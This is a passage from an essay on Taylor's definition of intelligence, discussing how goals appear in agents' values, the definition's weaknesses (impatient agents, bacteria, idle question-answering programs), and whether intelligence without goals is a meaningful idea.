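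Taylor then compares agents that are equally intelligent and asks what else makes an important difference to their behaviour. The paperclip and staple machines might act alike for a long time while they gathered resources, but they would eventually make different things. That looks like a difference in goals. She doesn't assume that every agent has a neat final goal, and she gives a mouse's brain as an example where it is hard to say what one would be.

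One of her examples shows how goals might appear in an agent's values. An agent at a junction goes left or right, then stays there forever. It could place any value on each side, but the value of being at the junction must equal the higher of the two, because the agent will choose that side. Only the values of left and right are therefore free to vary, as goals are. Changing the junction's value alone would make the agent's values inconsistent without giving it a new goal.

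Taylor recognises several problems with her definition. An agent whose goal was to die as soon as possible would gather few resources, however clever it was. A very impatient agent would also score badly. The definition seems to undervalue the schoolteacher, who has gained little money or power from twenty years in an archive. A reference program that answers any question but acquires nothing would score close to zero. And if harvesting energy and spreading were enough, bacteria would score fairly well, as they do when survival is the measure.

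Taylor's definition also keeps test goals, but it replaces a single goal, such as making staples, with others that would help agents with many different aims. This makes comparisons between those agents fairer, but someone still has to decide which resources count and how much.

So "intelligence without goals" is empty if it means intelligence without any test goal. Intelligence without attributed goals is a clear enough idea, but there may be few examples of it, because once a system reliably passes a test, an observer can usually predict its answers by supposing that it is trying to pass.

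A definition of intelligence is not empty just because it doesn't require a system to have goals of its own. A reference program can have no goals and sit idle, and we can still rank it above another program, and both above a rock, based on what each would do if someone asked it a question.
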